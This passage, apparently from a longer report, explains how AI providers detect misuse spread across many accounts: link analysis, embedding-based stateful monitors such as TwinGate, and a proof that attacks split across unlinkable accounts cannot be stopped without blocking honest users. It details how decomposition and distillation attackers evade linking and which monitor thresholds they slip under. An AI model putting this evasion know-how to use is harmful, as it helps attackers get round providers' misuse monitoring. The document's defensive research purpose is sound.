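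A running score also reveals less about users than a buffer does, because the score contains no text and the buffer holds a selection of each user's most sensitive requests. Some business customers don't allow the provider to keep either. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta of a system for these customers in November 2026. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

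Brown and colleagues assumed in their benchmark that the provider can trace all of a user's prompts to one stable account. They acknowledge that a determined attacker could switch accounts, though doing so may look unusual. If an attacker divides twenty signals evenly among five accounts, each account has four signals and, in the first example above, a 0.016 percent probability of belonging to an attacker. The running scores don't help until the provider combines those accounts. Brown and colleagues took up this problem a year later in their work on distributed agent attacks.

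## Linking accounts by identity, payment and device

An attacker who spreads a task over five accounts leaves each one with a low risk score, so the provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can add up the evidence. Link analysis does this by looking for things the accounts share, such as a payment card, a phone number or a device. It works well when an attacker reuses something rare, but is much less reliable with attributes that many strangers share. It fails when a person's requests reach the provider through a reseller or an app.

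### How banks use links

A bank can represent its customers as a graph, with accounts as nodes and shared cards, addresses, phones or devices as edges. It then scores connected accounts as a group. An account with a clean record may deserve a closer look if it shares a phone with three accounts the bank has closed for fraud. Payments can also serve as edges, as in the Grab case described earlier.

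Van Vlasselaer, Bravo and colleagues (2015), in *APATE*, built such a graph from online payments at a large Belgian card issuer. Their graph connects cardholders to merchants through the payments between them, and suspicion spreads from known frauds as follows:

1. Each confirmed fraudulent payment gets a starting score, which is higher if the fraud is recent.
2. Every node divides its score among its neighbors, with more going along recent edges.
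3. The program calculates new scores as 0.85 × (what each node received) + 0.15 × (its starting score).
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the scores stop changing.

An AI provider could run the same calculation on accounts and the attributes they share. As an illustration, suppose a banned account's only link is to a payment card that one other account also uses, and all links are equally recent. The second account scores 0.195. If the link is instead to a network address that 999 other accounts use, each of them scores only about 0.0004, because the same suspicion is divided among many more accounts.

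Van Vlasselaer and colleagues tested their system on about 3.3 million payments, of which 0.78 percent were fraudulent. They combined the network scores with details of each payment and the customer's spending history. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, their best model caught 87.4 percent of the frauds. If fraud was also 0.78 percent of payments in the test week, about 41 percent of the payments the model flagged were fraudulent. Two other types of model caught 76 and 77 percent with the same information, so the network scores don't fully explain the best model's performance.

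Later systems learn how to describe each node's place in the network instead of using a fixed formula. *CATCHM* (Van Belle, Baesens and De Weerdt, 2022) does this for card fraud. But methods that spread suspicion from known cases need known cases to start from. An AI provider doesn't have victims' reports, so it would have to start from the accounts it has banned.

### How much a shared attribute proves

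The standard rule for weighing shared attributes comes from the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published *A Theory for Record Linkage* in 1969. They wanted to decide whether two records in different files, such as a census and a hospital register, described the same person. Their rule uses two probabilities for each attribute:

- m is the probability that two records of the same person agree on it.
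- u is the probability that two records of different people agree on it.

If the records agree, the rule adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's total. If they disagree, it adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each added point doubles the odds of a match, so the arithmetic is the same as for a running risk score, but applied to pairs of accounts instead of single users. Pairs above an upper threshold count as linked, pairs below a lower one count as separate, and a person reviews the rest.

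Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and the chance that any two share an operator is 1 in 100,000, so the average account shares its operator with one other. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Shared attribute | m | u | Points added | Odds that one operator runs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 18.9 | 5 to 1 |
| Network address | 0.5 | 0.001 | 9.0 | 1 to 200 |

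Two accounts run by the same person are as likely to share a payment card as an IP address. Unrelated accounts, however, share an IP address 1,000 times as often as a card, because offices, universities and mobile networks put many customers behind one address. At these rates, the average account shares its IP address with 100 unrelated accounts and its card with 0.1.

These are averages, and an address that only two accounts have ever used is much better evidence than the address of a large campus. Fellegi and Sunter's method gives rare values more weight, so a shared rare surname counts for more than a shared common one.

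If two accounts share both a card and an address, adding the points gives odds of 2,500 to 1. That is correct only if the two matches are independent, but a married couple may share both a card and a home internet connection. If most people who share a card are couples like this, the shared address adds almost no evidence that one person holds both accounts.

The operator can also lower m, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.01, by using a different card for almost every account. A shared card would then add 13.3 points, and the odds would fall to 1 to 10, because most of the remaining matches would be between family members or colleagues. The absence of a shared card would barely change the score.

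### How weak links join strangers

The simplest way to form groups is to put two accounts together whenever a chain of edges connects them, but this can put many unrelated users in an attacker's group. Suppose an attacker has 50 accounts that all use one payment card, and logs in to one of them from a university network that 2,000 students use (illustrative numbers again). The two groups merge, and about 98 percent of the combined group's members are students.

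Banning the group would shut out 2,000 innocent students. Adding up its members' risk scores would also be a mistake. In the earlier example of a running score, twenty weak signals raised the probability of an attacker to 91 percent. If one student in a hundred asked a single suspicious question, these students would produce twenty such signals without any attacker.

Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1960 that when links are random, groups of linked nodes stay small if nodes average fewer than one link each, but a single giant group forms above that threshold. In the example above, accounts average 0.1 false links through cards, well below the threshold, and 100 through addresses, far above it. Real addresses are less likely to produce a giant group than this suggests, because people on one network are mostly linked to each other. But people also carry laptops between home, work and cafés,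 and each move can join two groups.

A provider can ignore attributes that too many accounts share, require a minimum number of points for each link, or merge two groups only if several separate links connect them. It can also give links less weight as they age, as Van Vlasselaer and colleagues do, since a network address may pass to a new customer. All of these precautions lose some true links. For example, an attacker whose accounts share only a busy network address would again look like several unrelated people.

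### What AI companies have found

The most detailed public evidence of account linking at AI companies comes from cases of illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. In its February 2026 post on the three Chinese developers, Anthropic said it had used matching network addresses, request metadata (data about a request other than its text) and infrastructure to attribute the distillation campaigns. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

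The clues differed between campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, apparently to spread the load. Moonshot AI used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognize as one operation, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans.

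By September, the campaigns had grown, and Anthropic had reported further distillation by seven Chinese labs, including more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. Its report gives enough detail to calculate how heavily each account was used in four of the campaigns.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
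| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | Fewer than 6 |

A limit on requests per account might have slowed Alibaba, but it would not have affected Moonshot. Moonshot's accounts were less active on average than those of many ordinary customers, and only the network as a whole was unusual.

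One of Alibaba's two main pools had nearly 5,000 accounts and used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary household connections. These tools hide the attributes that link analysis normally relies on. Anthropic still found the accounts, but says only that it used metadata and looked for signs of irregular activity. Residential proxies also create false links, because a family whose connection carries the traffic may also have an AI account.

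Correctly linked accounts can still serve more than one customer. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three companies bought access through the same proxy services. Grouping those accounts identifies the supplier, but treating all their requests as one customer's project would be wrong.

Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to an organization and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. It also requires some suspicious users to verify their identity, and bans those who fail. Even large bans have had limited effect. When the company banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. In May 2026, it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but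 the operator was back within days.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar network, first seen in early July 2026, that tried to extract the normally hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts, or about four per account.

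OpenAI tied a core cluster of this activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has rejected the American distillation allegations. To ban a network's accounts, a provider only needs to show that they belong together, which takes less evidence than naming the organization behind them.

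OpenAI also links accounts when it handles scams and propaganda. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, and that it looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". In August 2026, it banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. To block a returning scammer, a provider must recognize something the new account shares with the old ones.

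OpenAI's October threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that OpenAI banned accounts linked to both. The Russian campaign ran a fake research center whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. If those employees had used AI accounts that the center paid for, link analysis would have correctly connected them to the campaign, but they would still have been innocent.

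These reports show that companies can find large networks, but not how many they miss. They also provide little evidence about small ones. If, for illustration, an operator accidentally reused a card on one account in a thousand, a network of 5,000 accounts would contain about five such slips, enough to give investigators a lead. Someone who splits a task into six fragments needs only six accounts, and the chance of even one slip would be about 0.6 percent.

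### Where the user disappears

Link analysis connects accounts, but one account may have many users. Anthropic investigated an account that someone had used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. The account had a randomly generated email address, and its operator had logged in through proxies shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. That link was useful, but the account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had drafted the grant application in about an hour.

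A user-level risk score for that account would have combined the activity of all the customers sharing it, so it would not have described any one of them. The customer's hour of work would have been a small part of the total, and the other customers' requests could have made that work look more or less suspicious. Banning the account cuts off all the customers, but each can go to another reseller.

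Sometimes people use an account without knowing it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if their own models had written them. One of Moonshot's customers was an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. Even perfect link analysis would have traced that engineer's requests only to Moonshot.

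NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes other ways in which users' identities are hidden. It reports that some aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service, automatically obscure information about their users, and that Chinese AI companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

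The agencies advise AI companies to compare each account's usage with its subscription and to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. These checks can suggest that several people share an account, but they can't identify who wrote a particular request. Legitimate businesses share accounts too, so sharing is weak evidence of misuse. The agencies also recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, because a campaign may automatically switch to another of these services when one company blocks it.

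When an attacker uses stolen credentials, payment and business details would link the attack to an innocent company. In one group of cases that Anthropic investigated, criminals stole companies' API keys, the codes that let a program use an AI model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The payment card and business details behind such a key belong to the company it was stolen from. A change in how the key is used would be a better clue.

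### Identifying an app's users

If an app sends all its users' requests through a single account and one user misuses the model, the provider may have to choose between blocking the whole app and doing nothing.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the safety identifier, a fixed code for each of an app's users that the developer attaches to every request from that user. OpenAI suggests making the code by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which means converting it into a scrambled string. This lets OpenAI group one user's requests without receiving the email address itself. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session ID instead, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*.

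If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can delay the reply while it runs more checks. If it is confident of a violation, it can block the user's identifier from its models without blocking the app's other users. OpenAI may currently do this for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. A developer whose app repeatedly produces high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the developer's access to GPT-5.

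A safety identifier shows at most that several requests came from the same account in the same app, not who the person is or whether they have other accounts there. A session ID used as the identifier shows even less, because a returning visitor may get a new one. OpenAI therefore tells developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, so a block is only as effective as the app's sign-up checks. A mistaken block is also hard to correct, because OpenAI currently can't unblock an individual identifier.

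Identifiers from different apps usually can't be compared. Two apps that hashed the same email address in the same way would produce the same code, but one app might use email addresses and the other its own customer numbers. Even within one app, an identifier doesn't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or between sessions, so the developer has to send it again for each one.

A user's identifier can reach the model provider through intermediaries if each one passes it on. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* explains how developers who reach models through the cloud company's gateway can attach one to each request. But OpenAI recommends identifiers without requiring them, and it relies on developers to report them truthfully. They work well when an honest developer has a few dishonest users. A reseller that hides its customers has no reason to identify them, so the provider has little to compare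 except the requests themselves.

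## Linking accounts by what they ask for

Accounts that share no card, device or address may still be used to request parts of the same task. If the parts concern the same program, target or subject, a provider can group the accounts by comparing their requests. This catches some attacks that a message-level filter misses. But unrelated people also make similar requests, so similarity is much weaker evidence that one person runs the accounts than a shared card is.

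In an example Anthropic gives from the distillation campaigns, a typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business customer might write such a prompt, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, and the repetition revealed the campaign. A decomposition attack is harder to recognize because it has far fewer requests, and they may all be for different things.

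### Embeddings and clusters

To compare requests that use different words, a provider can run each one through a model that turns text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training makes the model produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. If the provider scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, it can measure the similarity of two texts by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results. A similarity of 1 means the lists are identical, and one near 0 means the texts have little in common.

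In this illustration, each request has a made-up embedding of two numbers. Suppose one account asks how to read a router's settings, with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and another asks how to list the devices connected to that router, with the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A request for a cake recipe, with the embedding (−0.6, 0.8), has a similarity of 0 to the first request.

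A cluster is a group of requests with similar embeddings. Its center is the average of those embeddings, scaled to length 1. For the two router questions, the center is about (0.71, 0.71). A third router question at (0.96, 0.28) has a similarity of 0.88 to that center, so it joins the cluster if the provider requires at least 0.8. The cake recipe has a similarity of 0.14 and starts its own cluster.

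### A monitor that collects evidence across accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor on this principle in 2026, a year after their benchmark with the 30-prompt buffer. It handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor, which reads only the current conversation, rates how suspicious it is from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation so far into a list of numbers.
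3. The system compares this list with the center of every existing cluster. The conversation joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and the center shifts slightly toward it. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster's buffer stores the conversation with its score. The buffer holds entries from all accounts, without duplicates and with the most suspicious first.
5. If enough evidence has built up, the system passes the case to a language model.
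6. The language model reads the current conversation together with the most suspicious earlier ones from the cluster, then allows or refuses the request.

The fifth step is triggered when the current request looks suspicious, but not suspicious enough to refuse outright, or when a cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set limit and enough of them are above a minimum. Suppose a single request needs a score of 0.8 to trigger a review, and the limit for the sum of a cluster's five highest scores is 2 (illustrative numbers again). If five accounts each send a request that scores 0.45, none of the requests would trigger a review alone, but the fifth brings the cluster's total to 2.25 and triggers one.

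The language model is instructed to give more weight to related evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions.

Like the earlier buffer, this design depends on the first score. If the same five requests scored 0.05 each, they would add up to only 0.25 and would not reach the language model, even if they clustered tightly.

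### Why cluster centers save time

The monitor has to decide before the user gets a reply, so it can't reread everyone's conversations each time. If there are N earlier conversations and each embedding has d numbers, sorting all of them into clusters again takes computation proportional to dN². Comparing only the new conversation with every earlier one takes dN. Comparing it with M cluster centers and ranking the results takes

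dM + M log M.

For example, if a million earlier conversations are grouped into 1,000 clusters, checking a new conversation against the cluster centers takes 1,000 comparisons, checking it against every earlier conversation takes a million, and regrouping everything could take half a trillion. Periodic regrouping is still practical when nobody is waiting for an answer, as in privacy-preserving research on how people use AI.

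The system rarely calls the language model that reads several conversations at once, which is the part that uses the most compute. Brown and colleagues found that about 99 percent of requests took hardly longer than under the standard monitor.

### How well it caught distributed attacks

For their tests, Brown and colleagues needed an attack that was spread over accounts and could also succeed. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model, plan each attack and hand out narrow jobs to GPT-5.2 agents that never saw the overall goal. On ten hard exercises from a public security benchmark, gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself and 37 to 40 percent with these helpers. (GLM-5, a stronger open model, solved 90 percent by itself.)

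They then mixed 50 such attacks into records of ordinary coding and web-browsing tasks, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They repeated this with five different samples of harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request. Both the standard and the stateful monitor used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

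| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor, which looks across accounts, caught roughly 6 to 12 percentage points more of the attacks than the standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, or caught the same number with half the false positives. That is a useful gain, but the standard monitor already caught most of what the stateful one did. Some of the fragments in this test evidently looked harmful on their own, because the standard monitor could catch more than half of the attacks.

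More harmless traffic made attacks harder to detect. To catch about 85 percent of them, the stateful monitor needed a false-positive rate of around 3 percent when harmless traffic outnumbered attack traffic ten to one, and 4.3 percent at a hundred to one. One likely reason is that harmless conversations on related subjects land in the same clusters as the attack's fragments and crowd them out. Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage over the standard monitor narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large.

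Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 1.47 percent, is high for a real service. One of the test streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At that rate, the monitor would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations. Even if it caught every harmful one, at most about 40 percent of the conversations it interrupted would be harmful. If only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, it would interrupt about 1,470 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

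The stateful monitor also caught attacks sooner. At a hundred to one, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3 percent of attacks. Part of the difference comes from the stateful monitor's higher recall, because a missed attack counts as detected at the end. Still, twelve steps can matter. In a separate comparison, the distributed attack could carry out nearly the whole break-in before a standard monitor detected it.

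Six testers with full access to the monitor attacked successive versions for two months, and Brown and colleagues used the results to improve it. They were surprised that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak tend to reuse variations of the same text, even after switching accounts, so these variations end up in the same cluster.

The monitor became more likely to flag a harmful request as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation helped only at first. This suggests that evidence from other accounts helps the monitor detect harmful requests, though the language model was also instructed to take such evidence more seriously.

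### Teaching a model which fragments belong together

An ordinary embedding groups requests by subject, but fragments of one task may have different subjects. For example, a script that goes through a computer's folders is useful for both backups and ransomware. Its embedding will be close to those of other file-handling scripts and may be far from those of the other fragments of a ransomware attack.

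*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an embedding model to group requests by the harmful task they serve. It assumes the worst case for the provider, in which all requests arrive in one anonymous stream without usable accounts, sessions or network addresses, so it can group them only by their text.

The dataset for training and testing TwinGate contains more than 3.62 million requests, including about 604,000 stand-alone harmless requests and the fragments of about 251,000 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones. The same three models split both kinds of task so that TwinGate couldn't tell them apart by writing style. A split harmful task stayed in the dataset only if the combined answers got the highest rating for harm.

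The training method is a form of contrastive learning, which moves some embeddings closer together and others apart. For each harmful fragment i, the model tries to reduce

loss = −(1 / |P|) × Σ log( e^(s_ip / τ) / Σ e^(s_ij / τ) ).

P is the set of other requests in the training batch that belong to the same harmful task, and the outer sum runs over each p in P. The inner sum runs over every other request j in the batch, harmful or not. The similarity of two embeddings is s, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

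Suppose, for illustration, that a batch contains one other fragment of the same task and one harmless request, and that τ is 0.1. If both have a similarity of 0.6 to fragment i, the fraction inside the logarithm is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the other fragment's similarity to 0.8 and lowers the harmless request's to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.02.

Harmless requests appear only in the inner sum, so training pushes them away from harmful fragments but never pulls them toward each other. If it did pull them together, honest users with related requests would form tight groups that looked like attacks. A version that treated harmless and harmful tasks alike did far worse.

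Two fragments of a harmful task may have no visible connection, so the training data also includes the undivided task. Each fragment has something in common with the whole task, and training that moves the fragments toward it also brings them closer to one another. Sun and colleagues left the undivided tasks out of the tests because an attacker would never send them.

### How TwinGate decides

TwinGate uses the trained model alongside an ordinary embedding model that stays unchanged. When a request arrives, the system takes these steps:

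1. It uses the ordinary model to look for an earlier request with almost the same meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, it uses the trained model to find the closest earlier request. If the similarity is above a threshold, it blocks the new one.
3. If there is no close match, it allows the request.
4. It stores both embeddings and the decision for later comparisons.

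Without the first step, the second person to ask a popular question could match the first person and get blocked. The second step needs only one close match, so the system can react quickly, but the first fragment of a new attack nearly always gets through.

In tests, TwinGate blocked at least one fragment in more than 76 percent of harmful tasks that the model had not seen in training, and it blocked fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests. The first block came at fragment 2.65 on average, so an attacker would typically get one or two answers first. When Sun and colleagues required three close matches instead of one, recall fell from 77 to 51 percent and the average first block came at fragment 4.11.

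An automated attacker that could retry after being blocked succeeded 99 percent of the time without a defense and 9 percent of the time with TwinGate. Its failed attempts made it easier to catch because they gave the system more fragments to match. Attackers who knew exactly how TwinGate worked raised their success rate to at most 18 percent.

TwinGate is also fast. On four graphics processors (GPUs), it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99 percent took less than 0.3 seconds. Filters based on larger language models handled about 200 a second on the same machine. TwinGate reaches this speed even though it compares each request with every stored one, which Brown and colleagues had thought would take too much computation. At this scale, the main benefit of their clusters may be that they collect evidence for a language model to read.

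### Why TwinGate's results may not carry over

The test made honest users easier to recognize than they would be in practice. Sun and colleagues removed harmless requests that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe, which probably included many questions from nurses, security testers and others who work on sensitive subjects. The false-positive rate of 0.2 percent among the remaining users is therefore weak evidence of how often the method would wrongly flag these professionals, who are the honest users most likely to ask for the same help as an attacker.

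The harmful tasks also came from public collections of plainly dangerous requests, while the harmless ones came from general instruction datasets, so TwinGate may have learned partly to recognize dangerous subjects. Three models had split the tasks, and Sun and colleagues left one of them out of training to check that TwinGate hadn't just learned those models' ways of splitting tasks. Performance fell only slightly, but the omitted model was closely related to one that stayed in. Tasks split by a human attacker or a very different model might be harder to match.

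The dataset also had a high share of harmful tasks, at about 1 percent of all tasks and stand-alone requests. A real service would have a much smaller share and far more traffic to store. TwinGate searches its whole memory for the closest match, so a longer history gives a harmless request more chances to match something by accident. If every stored request were equally likely to cause a false match, a history 100 times as long would raise a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent to about 18 percent. The provider could require closer matches but would then miss more attacks.

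Detecting slow attacks requires storing requests for a long time. One GPU could hold about six million requests before the system slowed down sharply, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. Storing 30 days of traffic at that rate would take 432 such GPUs for each of the two embedding models. Merging similar entries can help, because TwinGate still worked well with room for only a quarter of the requests. That would reduce the number to 108 GPUs per model, which a large provider could afford.

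The results also don't seem to hold under harder conditions. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a later paper that Sun also led, tested adapted versions of TwinGate and the monitor by Brown and colleagues. Neither stopped any attacks within the allowed rate of false blocks.

### What similar requests prove

The rule for weighing a shared card or address also applies to shared subjects. Suppose two accounts with the same operator have a 50 percent chance of landing in the same cluster, while two unrelated accounts have a 0.5 percent chance (illustrative numbers again). Sharing a cluster then multiplies the odds that two accounts have the same operator by 100. Odds that start at 1 to 100,000 rise to only 1 to 1,000.

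In the earlier example, a shared network address multiplied the odds by 500. Adding that clue here would raise the odds to 1:2. But the two clues often have a common cause. Students on the same course share a campus network and an assignment, and employees of one company share an office and a project.

A computer security class can look like an attack distributed across accounts. If 30 students get an exercise on breaking into a practice server, they will ask about scanning that server, its weaknesses and how to get access, all within a few days. Similarly, when a company discloses a serious flaw in popular software, thousands of administrators may ask how it works on the same afternoon, along with some people who want to exploit it.

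How much the accounts' requests overlap may help tell these cases apart. Students tend to repeat each other's questions because each has to do the whole assignment, while an attacker has little reason to request the same answer thirty times. A cluster is therefore more suspicious if each account asks for a different piece than if they all ask for the same pieces. This isn't conclusive, because a team of engineers also divides up its work.

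Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured how often honest groups cause this problem in real ChatGPT conversations. Khilar added a simulated distillation campaign of 50 accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user. A detector searched for groups of accounts whose requests differed from earlier traffic in the same way. In 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the detector caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent.

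But the detector couldn't distinguish a campaign from an honest group with a shared project. In earlier weeks of the data, it flagged groups of 3 or 10 accounts that were only testing a model on a public set of math problems 79 to 80 percent of the time, about as often as it flagged real distillation. Coordination among ordinary users also doubled between two periods of the same records, so what counts as unusual changes over time.

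The added accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in each week's sample. When their share was 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms low and caught campaigns reliably. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attackers would be 0.05 percent. A decomposition attack would probably be even harder to detect this way, because the simulated campaigns sent about 1,640 requests a week and an attacker may need only a few dozen in total.

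Besides their subject, requests contain other clues that can help link accounts. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions by their tool use and the writing style of their prompts, including punctuation and short runs of letters. The paper studied attackers who planted instructions for a company's various AI agents. Its method ranked a pair of sessions from the same campaign above an unrelated pair 82 percent of the time. That is well above chance, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of sessions. Among 1,000 unrelated sessions there are 499,500 pairs, so even a 1 percent error rate would create about 5,000 false links.

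Similarity works much better when the provider already knows some of an attacker's accounts. When Khilar gave the method 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, it found 96 to 100 percent of the whole group. The test favored the method, because Khilar also gave it the campaign's size and chose its thresholds using the test data. Still, the result suggests that it makes sense to identify the first few accounts through a shared card or device, then use the content of their requests to find the rest.

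## What monitors cannot detect when accounts cannot be linked

If an attacker's accounts look no more related to each other than strangers' accounts do, a provider can stop a decomposition attack only by also refusing honest users who ask for the same help. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026) proves this under certain conditions and calculates how many honest requests the provider would have to block. A better monitor would still have to block honest requests. Evidence from outside the requests, such as proof of who holds each account, can make this unnecessary, but AI providers collect much less of this evidence than banks do.

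### One attacker or several strangers

Suppose a harmful task needs three answers, A, B and C, and honest users also ask for each of them. One evening, three new accounts each request a different one, using different payment cards, devices and networks. One person may control all three accounts and combine the answers, or three strangers may each need one answer for their own work.

The provider's records are the same whether the accounts belong to one person or to strangers, so any rule it applies to them gives the same result, or the same odds if the rule involves chance. Allowing all three requests lets the attack succeed if one person holds the accounts, while blocking any of them turns away an innocent user if the users are strangers.

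A model that understands text better may work out exactly what an answer can be used for, but it still can't tell where the answer goes after the user receives it. The paper proves that the same limit applies to everything a provider can calculate from the requests, including embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries and draft replies. For example, the draft reply to a given request is the same whether an attacker or an unrelated user sent it, so checking the draft adds no evidence about who will combine it with other answers.

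The paper distinguishes a linkable group, which is the set of requests a provider can connect to each other, from an access coalition, which is whoever can combine a set of answers. An attacker with fifty unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over fifty linkable groups, while a reseller's account is one linkable group that serves many coalitions.

The provider can still make an informed guess. If unrelated users almost never asked for A, B and C on the same evening, blocking one of the requests would usually be right. How well guessing works depends on how many honest users want the same answers and how those users appear to the provider.

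### The lowest possible attack success

The paper's main result concerns an ideal monitor with unlimited computing power. Its information includes every request so far, which requests it can link, and exactly what each answer would let the user do, but not who will combine the answers. The attacker follows a fixed plan and sends each fragment once, in requests that look no different from the matched benign ones.

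A monitor can stop a task by blocking only one of its fragments. But it has to block that fragment for everyone, because it can't identify which request is the attacker's. The least disruptive choice is the fragment that the fewest honest users want.

Suppose 10 honest users ask for A, 20 for B and 50 for C. Blocking A for everyone stops the attack but also blocks 10 honest requests. If the provider is willing to block only 5 honest requests on average, it can toss a coin and block A for everyone if it lands heads. The attack then succeeds half the time, which is the lowest rate any rule can achieve within that limit.

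The general formula is

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B / D).

B is the average number of matched benign requests that the provider blocks during one attack campaign. D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. It equals the number of honest requests for each task's least requested fragment (10 in the example), summed over all tasks. Attack success here means the success rate on the task that the provider protects least.

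The paper's benchmark has 91 tasks split into 365 fragments. In the simplest version, each fragment has one matched benign request, so each task adds 1 to D. If the provider blocks 1 percent of the 365 matched requests, B is 3.65 and the lowest attack success is 1 − 3.65 / 91, or about 96 percent.

| | One matched request per fragment | Full set of matched requests |
|---|---|---|
| Matched benign requests | 365 | 11,393 |
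| D | 91 | 1,998 |
| Lowest attack success with 1% blocked | 96% | 94% |
| Share blocked to stop every attack | 24.93% | 17.54% |

A provider can do better on average by protecting some tasks more than others. With the full set, it could stop a quarter of the tasks by blocking 2.23 percent of the matched requests, about half of what equal protection would require. It would choose the tasks whose fragments the fewest honest users want. Protecting unusual capabilities therefore blocks far fewer honest requests than protecting ordinary programming help.

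Some fragments may also be useful for several tasks, so blocking one would disrupt more than one attack. When the researchers assumed that 80 percent of the fragments were shared between tasks, the cost of stopping every attack fell from 17.54 to 13.41 percent.

### When honest users are easy to recognize

These figures assume that honest users look as new to the provider as the attacker does. If all the honest requests for a fragment instead come through one account the provider already knows, the provider can block unfamiliar accounts that ask for it and let the known account continue. That account might belong to a company whose engineers need the same kind of script every week.

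With such stable groups, the provider can stop every attack by blocking about 0.80 percent of matched requests, down from 17.54 percent. That is 91 of 11,393 requests, or roughly one per task, because the provider blocks each group only the first time it appears.

Real customers probably fall somewhere in between. When the researchers assigned honest requests to groups at random and blocked 1 percent of them, the median attack success rate was 80 percent, and nine in ten results were between 36 and 91 percent. Blocking mainly harms new honest customers, because the provider can easily spare a customer it has known for years but can't tell a new honest customer from a new attacker.

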